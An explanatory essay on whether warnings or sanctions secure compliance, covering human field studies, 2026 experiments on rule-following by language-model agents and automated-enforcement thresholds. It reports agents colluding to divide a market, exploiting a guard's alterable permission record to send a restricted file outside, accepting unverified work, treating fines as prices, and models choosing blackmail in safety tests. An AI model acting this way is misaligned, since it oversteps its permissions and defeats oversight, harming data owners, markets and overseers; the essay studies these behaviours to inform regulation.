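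The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than the argument for it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War, not from measurement, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, but it could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others.

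A company may also save money by waiting for the warning, disputing it and then negotiating a cheaper way to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite propose raising penalties and inspecting more often while the company resists, so that each month of delay costs more than it saves. This only works if the regulator actually escalates penalties and inspections.

The first fine also has to be large enough to deter violations. *A Fine Is a Price* describes a 20-week field study of 11 day-care centres. After four weeks, seven of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children ten or more minutes late. The number of late parents then rose sharply compared with the four centres that had no fine. Parents may have come to see the fine as the price of extra childcare. A provider could similarly treat a trivial fine as a cost of doing business.

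### Why punishing everyone can fail

Even a regulator with severe penalties may be unable to use them on many companies at once. Nyborg and Telle (2003) built a model around this limit in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*. They noted that economists had largely ignored warnings, although environmental agencies used them all the time.

In the main example, a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, and complying costs each firm $20,000 per period. The regulator has $100,000 to spend on prosecutions, which it divides equally among the cases against violators. Every dollar it spends on a case produces two dollars of penalty. If ten firms violate, each pays $20,000, the same as the cost of complying. If more than ten violate, each pays less than that, so violating is cheaper than complying. If firms expect each period's penalty to be the same as the last one's, they will then all violate in the next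 period.

A regulator can lose control by accident. Suppose every firm wants to comply, but each has a 0.8% chance of failing by mistake, perhaps because employees did not follow instructions. On average eight firms will fail in a period, and there is an 18% chance that more than ten will. Over 15 periods, the chance of this happening at least once is more than 95%. The regulator then cannot regain control without a much larger budget. With these costs, just over $10,000 is enough to preserve full compliance if firms make no mistakes, but restoring it after every firm has begun to violate takes over $10 million.

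Now suppose the regulator warns first and prosecutes only firms that still have not complied by the end of the period. The chance that a firm fails twice is 0.008², or 0.0064%, so the regulator would prosecute about one firm every 16 periods. The chance of losing control in any one period falls to almost zero. The threat to prosecute remains credible because the regulator almost never has to carry it out.

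Nyborg and Telle's result assumes that the regulator checks every firm in every period, never misses a breach, and can issue warnings at no cost. It also assumes that a firm that complies late must also pay to prove it, so waiting never saves money. They say the conclusion may not hold if detection is unlikely or delay is profitable. Delay is profitable for the company that earns 100 a period until the regulator notices, so the result may not apply to it.

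They also treat the two mistakes as independent, but a firm that misread the rule once may well misread it again unless the warning is as specific as the diagnosis Marino and Lane's Inspector gives the Mechanic.

For automated enforcement, the model is a reason to be careful with better detection, which strengthens warnings only as long as the regulator can deal with the companies that ignore them. Software can multiply the number of known violators in a week, but the regulator will still have the same number of lawyers. If 30 firms ignored their warnings in Nyborg and Telle's example, the penalty for each would be under $7,000, about a third of the cost of compliance.

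### What happened when regulators sent letters

Field experiments can show how much of a warning's effect comes from the notice itself and how much from the threat behind it. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013) reports an experiment run with the agency that collects Austria's broadcasting fee, which cost households over €200 a year. The agency had compared residence records with its list of payers and identified 50,498 people who might be evading the fee. The researchers randomly chose 2,586 of them to receive no letter and sent each of the others one of six letters. Within 50 days, 7.7% of the people sent a letter had registered to pay, compared with 0.8% of those sent none.

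The standard letter asked recipients to explain within 14 days why they were not paying. Another version added that someone from the agency would contact them if they did not reply, and that they might face legal consequences and considerable costs. This explicit threat raised registrations from 8.6% to 9.7% of delivered letters, an increase of about one percentage point, compared with about seven from the standard letter.

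The two effects are not fully separate, because every letter came with a sheet stating the maximum fine. Each also came with a registration form and a prepaid envelope, which made complying easier. In a separate survey, the researchers found that the letters made people think detection was more likely. Part of the notice's effect may therefore have been deterrence, since recipients learned from the letter that the agency already suspected them, although their actual risk was the same whichever letter they received.

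A warning can have a large relative effect and still fail to persuade most evaders. The researchers did not know how many recipients owed the fee. If two in three did, the standard letter persuaded about 13% of them, and if one in three did, about 26%. The agency gave its field inspectors the names of people who did not reply, so a regulator without inspectors should probably expect a weaker response.

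The letters also helped to identify false alarms. Among people who received the standard letter, 29% replied by updating their details or showing that their household already paid, over three times the share who registered. Adding an appeal to fairness reduced these replies to 26% and did not increase registrations. A regulatory system that raises many false alarms therefore has good reason to make its warnings easy to answer and to leave out moral appeals. Fellner and colleagues think their findings may extend to letters about illegal downloading, such as France's copyright warnings.

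Threatening letters about tax have had mixed results. Fellner and colleagues describe a Danish experiment in which taxpayers reported more income after receiving letters that put their chance of an audit at 50% or 100%. In Minnesota, people with low and middle incomes reported more after receiving letters about a high risk of audit, but people with high incomes reported lower tax liabilities. The Minnesota researchers suggested that some taxpayers may have treated the audit as the start of a negotiation. A deterrent letter in Australia had no significant effect.

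Companies may be less responsive to warning letters. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports an experiment with Norwegian importers of goods that might contain hazardous substances, such as toys and electronics. The environmental agency had barely enforced the rules before 2007. It then sent a random selection of firms a letter saying that it would carry out more audits and reminding them of their duties. Telle found that the letter had no effect on compliance, even though the agency did carry out more audits.

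The audits themselves did reduce breaches. The agency carried out 534 between 2008 and 2010, again choosing firms at random within groups. It found breaches at 41% of firms it had not audited the year before and at 26% of those it had. Firms improved more after on-site audits than after auditing themselves.

Telle attributes the letter's failure to the agency's heavy use of warnings. If a firm expects only a warning the first time an auditor finds a breach, more audits do not make that first breach more expensive. If firms wait for a warning before they comply, that would also help explain why the audits seemed so effective. But the letter may have failed because firms did not believe that audits would increase, and the audits may have worked because auditors taught firms how to comply. The comparison for the letter also rests on only about 320 audits, so it could have missed a small effect.

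The Austrian letter told a particular person that the agency suspected them, while the Norwegian letter told firms in general that enforcement would increase. That may explain the difference in results, although the Austrian experiment dealt with households and the Norwegian one with companies. It suggests that a regulatory system should send notices about specific breaches and not expect much from announcing that it is watching.

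In Telle's experiment, auditors who visited firms found breaches at 54% of them, but when similar firms filled in the same form themselves, the agency found breaches at only 30%. The agency assigned the type of audit at random, so the real breach rates should have been about the same. A company's own statement that it has corrected a breach is therefore weak evidence, and a regulatory system that can repeat its original test after a warning should do so.

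### Who responds and who does not

Warnings should help most where the breach was a mistake. A company that did not know about the rule, or did not notice its software breaking it, has no reason to continue once it knows, and a fine would add little except resentment. Phlo's story about its Google ad, if accurate, is an example. Nyborg and Telle's model supports this view, but the Austrian letters do not test it directly. Although the letters worked on some evaders, Fellner and colleagues think the evaders in their experiment were probably deliberate rather than forgetful, because new residents appeared in the agency's data only after several months and so had plenty of time to register.

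Warnings help least when a company plans around them. It breaks the rule, benefits until the warning arrives, then apologises and stops. From outside, its first breach looks like an honest mistake. The difference may show only when the company commits a similar breach in another product, so the regulator should keep a record of warnings even after the company has complied.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe two more cases in which persuasion fails. In the first, some nursing home owners resented the regulator so much that they lost their businesses rather than comply. Fines cannot influence such owners, so the regulator has to be able to take away their licence. The second is an encounter that will not be repeated, such as when a traveller cheats customs in a foreign country, so a threat about next time has no effect. A provider that can close one account and open another under a new name is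 in the same position, and a regulator that cannot connect the two accounts will keep sending it first warnings.

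## Whether warnings work on AI agents

The evidence on warnings so far comes from companies and people, and it may not carry over to AI agents. An agent receives a warning as more text in its prompt, and it has money or a reputation to lose only if somebody builds these into its task. Human results did not carry over in one well-known game, in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

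Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a regulator's position, but their results appear to conflict. In a simulated market, enforcement had a large effect, while a written prohibition had little. In a simulated office, a detailed written rule prevented every breach, while one form of enforcement allowed 22.

### Two firms that could divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm, with instructions to maximise long-run profit, and decided every round how much of each product to make. Prices fell as total output rose. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes from round to round.

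Firms in this position can earn more by dividing the market, so that each sells only the product it makes cheaply and faces no competitor. The experiment replicates an earlier study in which a product's price starts at $100 and falls linearly as output rises. With those figures, dividing the market earns each firm about 25% more than competing. The firms can divide the market without an agreement, because each can see from the history that the other is withdrawing from one of the products.

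The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' output with what competing firms would have made. On the same figures, a competing firm would already devote about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run is graded severe when that share reaches roughly 84%, or when one firm supplies almost all of a product.

The enforcement used a *governance graph*, a public, machine-readable list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A detector, called the Oracle, checked the market's figures every round. It was ordinary code with fixed thresholds, and it looked for firms that changed output in the same direction at once, outputs that stayed unusually similar, a firm that dominated a product and a firm that specialised in one. When the figures crossed a threshold, it opened a case. A second program, the Controller,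 then moved the firm to its next standing if the graph permitted the move, and recorded this in a permanent log. The sanction ladder had these steps:

- **Warning.** The firm received a notice and paid nothing. The warning lapsed after a set time.
- **Fine.** The firm lost 35% of a round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated breaches, with a minimum of $200.
- **Suspension.** The firm could produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
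- **Return to good standing.** Two rounds of improved conduct earned a credit, which lowered the fine by one step. Fined firms could work their way back to a clean record, and suspensions expired.

Even the lowest fine exceeds the gain from dividing the market. A firm that earns 25% more and is then fined 35% of the total keeps about 81% of what it would have earned by competing. The ladder therefore meets the deterrence condition in any round where a fine is certain.

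The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Each set of 90 runs covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model against a copy of itself.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average grade (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 |

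Enforcement lowered the average collusion grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition had mixed effects, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93).

Publishing the ladder was rarely enough by itself. The Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. Some firms did not respond even to heavy fines. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid over $3,000 and faced a fine rate of 100%, yet it had not completed one clean round towards relief.

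Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not compare warnings alone with fines alone, so their experiment can't show how many firms would have stopped after a notice that carried no threat of a fine. The notices also gave firms more help than the prohibition did. Every round, each firm saw its own standing, its rival's standing and advice to make both products, so part of the improvement may come from the advice. Because the grade depends on how far firms specialise, a firm that took the advice would improve its grade whether or not buyers paid less. Total profits did fall by 16% compared with the runs without rules, but the fines account for some of that.

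In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain why the group expected the prohibition to fail. They cite safety tests in which leading models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this broke their instructions. They conclude that designers should set up penalties and monitoring so that obeying is the agent's best option, whatever its goals. The market results fit this argument, but the office results are harder to reconcile with it.

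### An agent with a restricted file

The office experiment comes from POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of AI agents. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a planning agent a file that belonged to its own organisation and a task that needed a specialist. The agent could use a specialist inside the organisation or send the file to a better one outside. The rules forbade sending it outside without approval, but doing so always earned the agent 10 points. Using the inside specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario. If the agent asked for approval first, it could use the outside specialist lawfully and earn 9.

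Four models each went through 96 scenarios under each of six regimes, for a total of 384 episodes per regime. A program with fixed rules decided whether a violation had occurred, so no model's judgement affected the count.

| Regime | Violations, of 384 | Tasks finished lawfully, of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
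| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusted a changeable record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checked the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule covered the excuses an agent might find for sending the file out: a better specialist was no reason to do so, and ordinary processing did not lift the restriction. It required the agent to use the inside specialist or ask for approval instead. No agent attempted a violation under this rule. Adding the file's original permission to the prompt brought back seven violations, so more information was not always better.

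The two guards were hard blocks that checked each action before it took effect, but they consulted different records. One relied on a local record of the file's permissions, which ordinary work could change even though nobody had lifted the original restriction. All 22 of its failures came from the 96 episodes in which this could happen. The other guard checked the original permission and any approval since, and it had no failures. Abdullah X built in the weakness deliberately to see whether agents would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 18 episodes and Mistral Small 4 in four, while the other two models never did. The instructions told the agents which record the guard relied on, but did not tell them to look for a way round it. A regulatory system needs a record that the regulated system cannot alter, as the example of the credit agent that fills in its own consent field also shows.

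Two regimes had no violations. With the detailed rule the agents did not attempt any, while with the reliable guard they tried in 51 episodes and the guard stopped them each time. A blocked agent could still choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 episodes (86%) it went on to finish the task lawfully. In the other seven it did not finish. The guard with the changeable record blocked agents in 32 episodes, of which 22 ended lawfully and eight in a later violation. A block can therefore also serve as a warning, because the agent learns that one route is closed while it still has time to take another. For this to work, a lawful route must remain and the guard must not have a gap.

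Both safety measures lowered agents' scores. On a scale that combined the value of the finished work with small deductions for delays, agents averaged 7.51 with no rule, 6.78 with the reliable guard and 6.24 with the detailed rule. Abdullah X chose the deductions, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Still, a rule that agents follow without exception may prevent more useful work than a guard that intervenes only when it has to.

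### Why the written rule worked in one experiment only

Neither experiment varied the likely causes one at a time, but other studies help to separate them. The most useful is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which put twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine and the pressure on the assistant, and ran each combination 25 times.

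Compliance depends partly on how clearly the rule is stated. In the office, there were 27 violations under a brief rule and none under a detailed one. In the purchasing study, ten of the twelve models complied every time when the prompt stated the regulation as a command. When the prompt only reported that the state had enacted a regulation, compliance fell to 60% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash.

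The market prohibition named and described market division, so it was not vague in the same way. But it also instructed each firm to set the quantities that would maximise its own profit, and even a competing firm specialises to some extent. The prohibition did not specify when specialising became an offence. The enforcement notices filled this gap by showing a firm that it had gone too far.

The profit from breaking a rule only partly explains whether agents break it. Without a rule, office agents never broke the restriction when the inside specialist paid as much as the outside one, and did so in 20.8% of episodes when the inside specialist paid only 2. Even at that lower payoff, they followed the detailed rule. Most purchasing models also obeyed a clear command that nearly doubled the price. Profit may have had more influence in the market because the firms saw their earnings every round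 and had instructions to keep looking for the most profitable allocation, whereas the purchasing assistant made one choice at a time and had no earnings of its own.

A lawful alternative that earns nearly as much should also help. The office agent gave up one point in ten if it asked for approval, whereas a firm that competed gave up about 20% of what it could earn from a divided market. That difference seems too small to explain the results by itself. Whether the agent can do its job at all without breaking the rule may matter more. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code under a rule that they must see the complete log of the work before accepting it. The logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and the agents could send each other only 200 characters at a time. Many pairs learned to accept work without seeing the complete log, because accurate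 acceptances earned points.

When Cahyono removed the character limit, the agents immediately went back to checking properly, and no penalty was needed. In 45 cases per model with deliberately faulty work, two models accepted none and the third accepted two. This is strong evidence for making a rule possible to follow before punishing anyone for breaking it. However, an impossible rule does not explain what happened in the market, where firms could have competed at any time.

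The last possible explanation is that the market and office experiments used different models. Models vary widely in how often they comply. Across the basic conditions of the purchasing study, the most compliant model obeyed the regulation 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. The developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply. In the market, the written prohibition helped most when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, lowering the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40. But none of the four models in the office experiment violated the rule, and neither did three others in a smaller test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a rule, those three together broke the restriction in 40.3% of episodes. It is unlikely that all seven happened to be more obedient than the three models in the market.

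The results probably differ mostly because the rules forbade different types of breach. The office rule forbade one recognisable act, sending the file out without approval, and named lawful alternatives. The market rule forbade a pattern that developed over many rounds from individually acceptable decisions, and the rest of the prompt urged the firm to earn more. A further experiment could test this explanation by giving the market firms a written numerical limit, such as a ceiling of 70% of output in one product, with no fines. If severe collusion then fell to almost nothing, the original prohibition failed because it was hard to apply. If it stayed near 44%, the profit motive would be the better explanation.

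Publishing a numerical limit could lead some agents to request the full amount even when they need less. In a separate test, Abdullah X had agents request shares of a limited supply of computing power, with a cap of 30 units each. When welfare-minded agents were told the cap, the number who requested exactly 30 units despite needing less rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. A short reminder to request only what the task required reduced that number to zero.

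### Warning an agent that has already broken the rule

A warning comes after a breach, unlike a rule in the prompt, which applies from the start. Cahyono's study allows the closest comparison because it starts with pairs of agents that already habitually accepted unverified work. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it under different conditions. In one, the agents lost 10 points for each such acceptance, which cancelled what an accurate acceptance earned, but they weren't told why. In another, they lost the same 10 points and also received an audit message naming the violation. The figures below are the share of episodes in which both agents still broke the rule.

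| Model | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no reliable effect on any model. Adding a message that explained the penalty made a large difference to GPT-6-Luna and a small one to DeepSeek. Gemini's change could be due to chance, since each figure is based on only 15 pairs. Cahyono did not test the message without the penalty, so the effect of a warning alone is still unknown. But the results suggest that a penalty without an explanation is a poor way to correct an agent.

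They also suggest that a regulator should warn early. Once the habit had formed, both agents still broke the rule in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes after being told that the points had stopped altogether. Wiping their memories stopped the rule-breaking every time. In the market experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, when the firms had less history to draw on. That may be one reason the ladder did better than Cahyono's late penalties.

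In the purchasing study, many models that had chosen an unlawful supplier switched to a lawful one when asked to double-check their answer, a much milder intervention than a warning. Models that had chosen lawfully kept their choice 80–100% of the time when asked. GLM 4.7 Flash instead tended to keep its unlawful choices and abandon its lawful ones.

Mentioning a penalty in a warning can make an agent less likely to comply. When Okamoto and colleagues added a small fine of $2,400 to the clear command and described an audit as unlikely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, though five of the twelve models still complied every time. Deterrence theory predicts that such a fine won't help, but not that it will reduce compliance. The models seem to have treated the fine as a price, as the parents at the day-care centres may have done. With a large fine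 and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

News of actual enforcement raised compliance. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the regulation and a small fine, and 92% of the time when the prompt also mentioned that the regulator had fined another company. A regulator could achieve this cheaply by publishing its decisions in a form that providers can pass on to their agents. But other text in the prompt can cancel the benefit. When the prompt mentioned only the regulation and a small fine, adding an employee's urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one model.

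The least encouraging evidence on sanctions comes from *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which simulated a town of ten agents that could rob, threaten or punch each other. A victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. When the software blocked criminal actions instead, no crimes took place in any run, although agents kept attempting them.

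That result is weaker evidence about agents in general than it seems. One agent, whose profile asked it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties, and every agent used the same Grok model. The penalties were also too weak, since agents reported only about a third of crimes. The researchers estimate that an agent gained 80 points from a typical crime and lost at most 69 on average, so continuing still brought a net gain. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when a signed record could prove a report and 28 when proof depended on witnesses, so certainty may have influenced them. The three researchers disclose that they also designed the software that refused the crimes.

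### How far the results reach

No direct replication of the market or office experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), the closest follow-up to the ladder, adapted its warnings, fines and suspensions to a market of 18 agents who bartered goods and could cheat by not delivering. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned 1,288 points with the ladder and 1,209 with no mechanism. They earned 1,556 when a neutral program could carry out a trade for both sides, which made cheating on that trade impossible.

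Honest agents earned 318 points in the first 50 rounds with or without the ladder. The ladder helped only after Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated. These programs followed a fixed script, so warnings could not change their behaviour, and the ladder could stop them only by suspending them. Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with one model, so the small gain may not be real.

Both original experiments are simpler than the settings in which a regulator would use warnings. The market had two firms and no contracts, and no new competitors could enter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms might learn to stay just below the detector's fixed thresholds. In the office experiment, only the planning agent made decisions, and it had to finish within six actions. Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would be a serious problem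 for an agent that handles thousands of files a day. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which varies one rule while keeping the agents and the task the same, reports that a rule can be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another. A regulator would therefore have to test a warning on the model and task in question.

The experiments also did not include a provider, a company that could respond to a sanction by changing its agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a sanction may have no effect on an agent if its prompt stays the same. A real provider can rewrite the prompt, replace the model or remove the agent's access to a tool. A regulatory system that finds an agent in breach should therefore send the warning to the provider as well.

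## When the system should act before a person has looked

A warning leaves the regulated system running until somebody responds, which may be too late. Whether the regulatory system should act directly, before a person reviews the case, depends on how likely the flag is to be right, how much harm it would do by acting on a wrong flag, and how much harm could occur if it waited when the flag was right.

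### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose the regulatory system has just flagged an AI agent, and a person will decide the case in *T* minutes. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, which on average equals the detector's precision. Let *h* be the harm a real breach does per minute, and *C* the harm done by stopping a compliant agent.

Waiting is a mistake only if the flag is right. The harm then continues for *T* minutes, so waiting costs *p* × *h* × *T* on average. Acting is a mistake only if the flag is wrong, so it costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. Acting first is better when

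*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *hT*).

This is the *act-or-wait test*, and the right-hand side of the second line is the threshold that *p* has to exceed.

Suppose a breach does 1,000 units of harm per minute and a wrong stop does 20,000. If a person takes 30 minutes to decide, the system should act first when the probability of a breach is above 20,000 / (20,000 + 30,000), or 0.40. If a person takes two minutes, the threshold rises to 20,000 / 22,000, or 0.91. A detector whose flags are right half the time should therefore act if review takes 30 minutes but wait if it takes two.

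The same formula gives the longest review time at which waiting is still better than acting immediately. With the single detector in the earlier example, which has a precision of 32%, the system should wait for a person unless review takes more than about 42 minutes. For two detectors with correlated errors, whose joint precision was 54%, the limit is about 17 minutes. For two with independent errors, whose joint precision was 96%, it is less than a minute.

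### Why slow review is not a reason by itself

On these figures, a regulator with too few staff could justify almost any amount of automation, because slow review lowers the threshold. But the calculation assumes that a wrong stop costs 20,000 however long it lasts. That may be true of an agent that misses an auction, but most stopped agents stay stopped, and their owners keep losing money, until someone reviews the case.

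If a wrong stop costs *c* per minute until review, then *C* is *cT*, and the threshold becomes

*cT* / (*cT* + *hT*) = *c* / (*c* + *h*).

The threshold does not depend on how long review takes, because a slower review lengthens both a real breach and the wrongful stoppage of a compliant agent in the same proportion. With *c* at 667 and *h* at 1,000, the threshold is 0.40 whether review takes two minutes or four hours.

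Many stops will have both an immediate cost and a cost for each minute they last. The last column of the table shows the threshold for a wrong stop that costs 5,000 immediately and 500 per minute after that.

| Minutes until review | Wrong stop costs 20,000 in total | Wrong stop costs 667 per minute | Wrong stop costs 5,000 plus 500 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
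| 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

All three assumptions lead to the same result when review takes 30 minutes, but to very different results when it takes four hours. In the last column the threshold never falls below 0.33, so the detector with 32% precision should not act first, however slow review is. A regulator with that detector would do better to improve it or hire more reviewers, since faster review reduces the harm from both mistakes.

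### Harm that does justify acting first

Review time cancels out only if the harm also grows steadily, but some breaches do all their damage at once. Suppose an agent would publish confidential records before anyone could review the flag, and this would do 100,000 of harm. A wrong stop again does 667 of harm per minute. Acting first is then better if *p* exceeds *cT* / (*cT* + 100,000), which is 0.17 for a 30-minute review and 0.01 for a two-minute one.

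Fast review has the opposite effect here from the one it had in the first example. A two-minute review comes too late to save the records, but it keeps a wrongful stop short, so a regulator with quick reviewers can let the system act on weaker evidence. This doesn't hold if the agent has already published the records when the detector flags it, because stopping it then prevents only further damage.

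Harm should count only to the extent that it can't be put right later. An agent that overcharges customers can appear to do a lot of damage per minute, but if the provider can refund them the next day, the lasting harm may be small. The same applies to the harm from wrongly stopping an agent. A delayed advertisement can usually run the next day, but a bid that misses its deadline is lost.

Review time also matters again when harm accelerates, as it could with malicious code that copies itself from one computer to the next. If a breach does no harm at first but the harm per minute rises by 100 every minute, the total after *T* minutes is 50*T*². If a wrong stop does 667 of harm per minute, the threshold falls from 0.87 for a two-minute review to 0.31 for 30 minutes and 0.05 for four hours.

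### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that reviewers decide correctly. If they sometimes clear real breaches, the harm continues after *T* minutes, and waiting does more harm than the formula estimates. The test also compares only a full stop with doing nothing, although milder actions may prevent most of the harm with less disruption.

The estimates behind the threshold will often be rough. If the cost of a wrong stop in the first example could be between 10,000 and 40,000, the threshold for a 30-minute review lies between 0.25 and 0.57. A detector that is right 54% of the time meets the threshold at the low end of this range but not at the high end. Precision is also an average over all flags, so a regulator should estimate it separately for different kinds of breach.

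A typical review time can be misleading. Suppose a person decides nine flags in ten within five minutes, but the tenth arrives at night and waits ten hours. The average wait is about 65 minutes. If a wrong stop costs 20,000 in total, a regulator that used the typical five minutes would set the threshold at 0.80, but the correct threshold, based on the average wait, is 0.24.

The cost of a wrong stop includes the losses of everyone who relies on the stopped system. If the provider loses 20,000 and 50 clinics that use its scheduling agent lose 2,000 each, the total is 120,000, and the threshold for a 30-minute review rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The regulator may not know who the customers are, so it should ask providers before it gives the enforcement system any power to stop their systems.

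The test also leaves out who is harmed by wrongful stops. At a threshold of 0.40, up to six in ten of the agents that the system stops may be compliant. The same few providers could receive most of the wrongful stops while everyone else benefits from the protection. A regulator could limit this by requiring a person to review the case first if the system has already wrongly stopped the same provider.

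### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Stock trading has well-documented examples of what happens when software warns and when it blocks, because financial regulators publish the details of serious failures. The controls in these cases belonged to the trading firms, not to a regulator.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value of the sale. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

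A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" over "Cancel all" without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped part of the basket, and the rest went on to Citigroup's trading system.

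| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket that the trader created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Orders that the hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| Orders that the trading system did not accept | $7 billion |
| Orders that reached the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Orders that automatic controls suspended during selling | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

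Software therefore stopped $255 billion before any selling began, and suspended most of the rest afterwards. The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the whole day, but an index of European shares still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen at 09:07, about 11 minutes after placing the order, and cancelled it at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The PRA later announced that the two regulators had fined the bank £61.6 million in total.

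The trader who made the mistake checked the order several times, but against a misleading figure. The field the trader used to confirm the order's value normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price data was missing that morning, so the software used −1 instead and displayed −58 million, which looked right. One soft block concerned the basket's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list and could not show the amount without the price. A second pop-up did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

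The hard blocks checked the size of each order, not the total value of the basket. They removed orders of more than $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the remaining basket was still over 3,000 times bigger than the trader intended. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total basket value since 2013. The FCA found that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one there, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident.

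The act-or-wait test strongly favours such a block. Suppose that holding back a genuine basket until a manager approves it costs $100,000, and that letting an erroneous one through costs $48 million, as it did here. The threshold is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 48), or about 0.2%, so blocking first would be worthwhile even if only one in 480 baskets above the limit were a mistake. Smaller errors would do less damage, so the threshold for a basket just over $4 billion is higher, but the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

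Automatic limits also need regular review. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

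At Knight Capital, an American broker, no automatic control stopped the orders, and the losses were almost ten times as large. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old function's activation signal, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on that server. The old function no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough.

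When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the router began turning 212 small customer orders into millions of orders. Over 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and acquired about $6.65 billion of positions it did not want. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records an SEC penalty of $12 million.

Starting at 8:01, well before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. According to the SEC, a procedure for acting on them could have prevented the losses.

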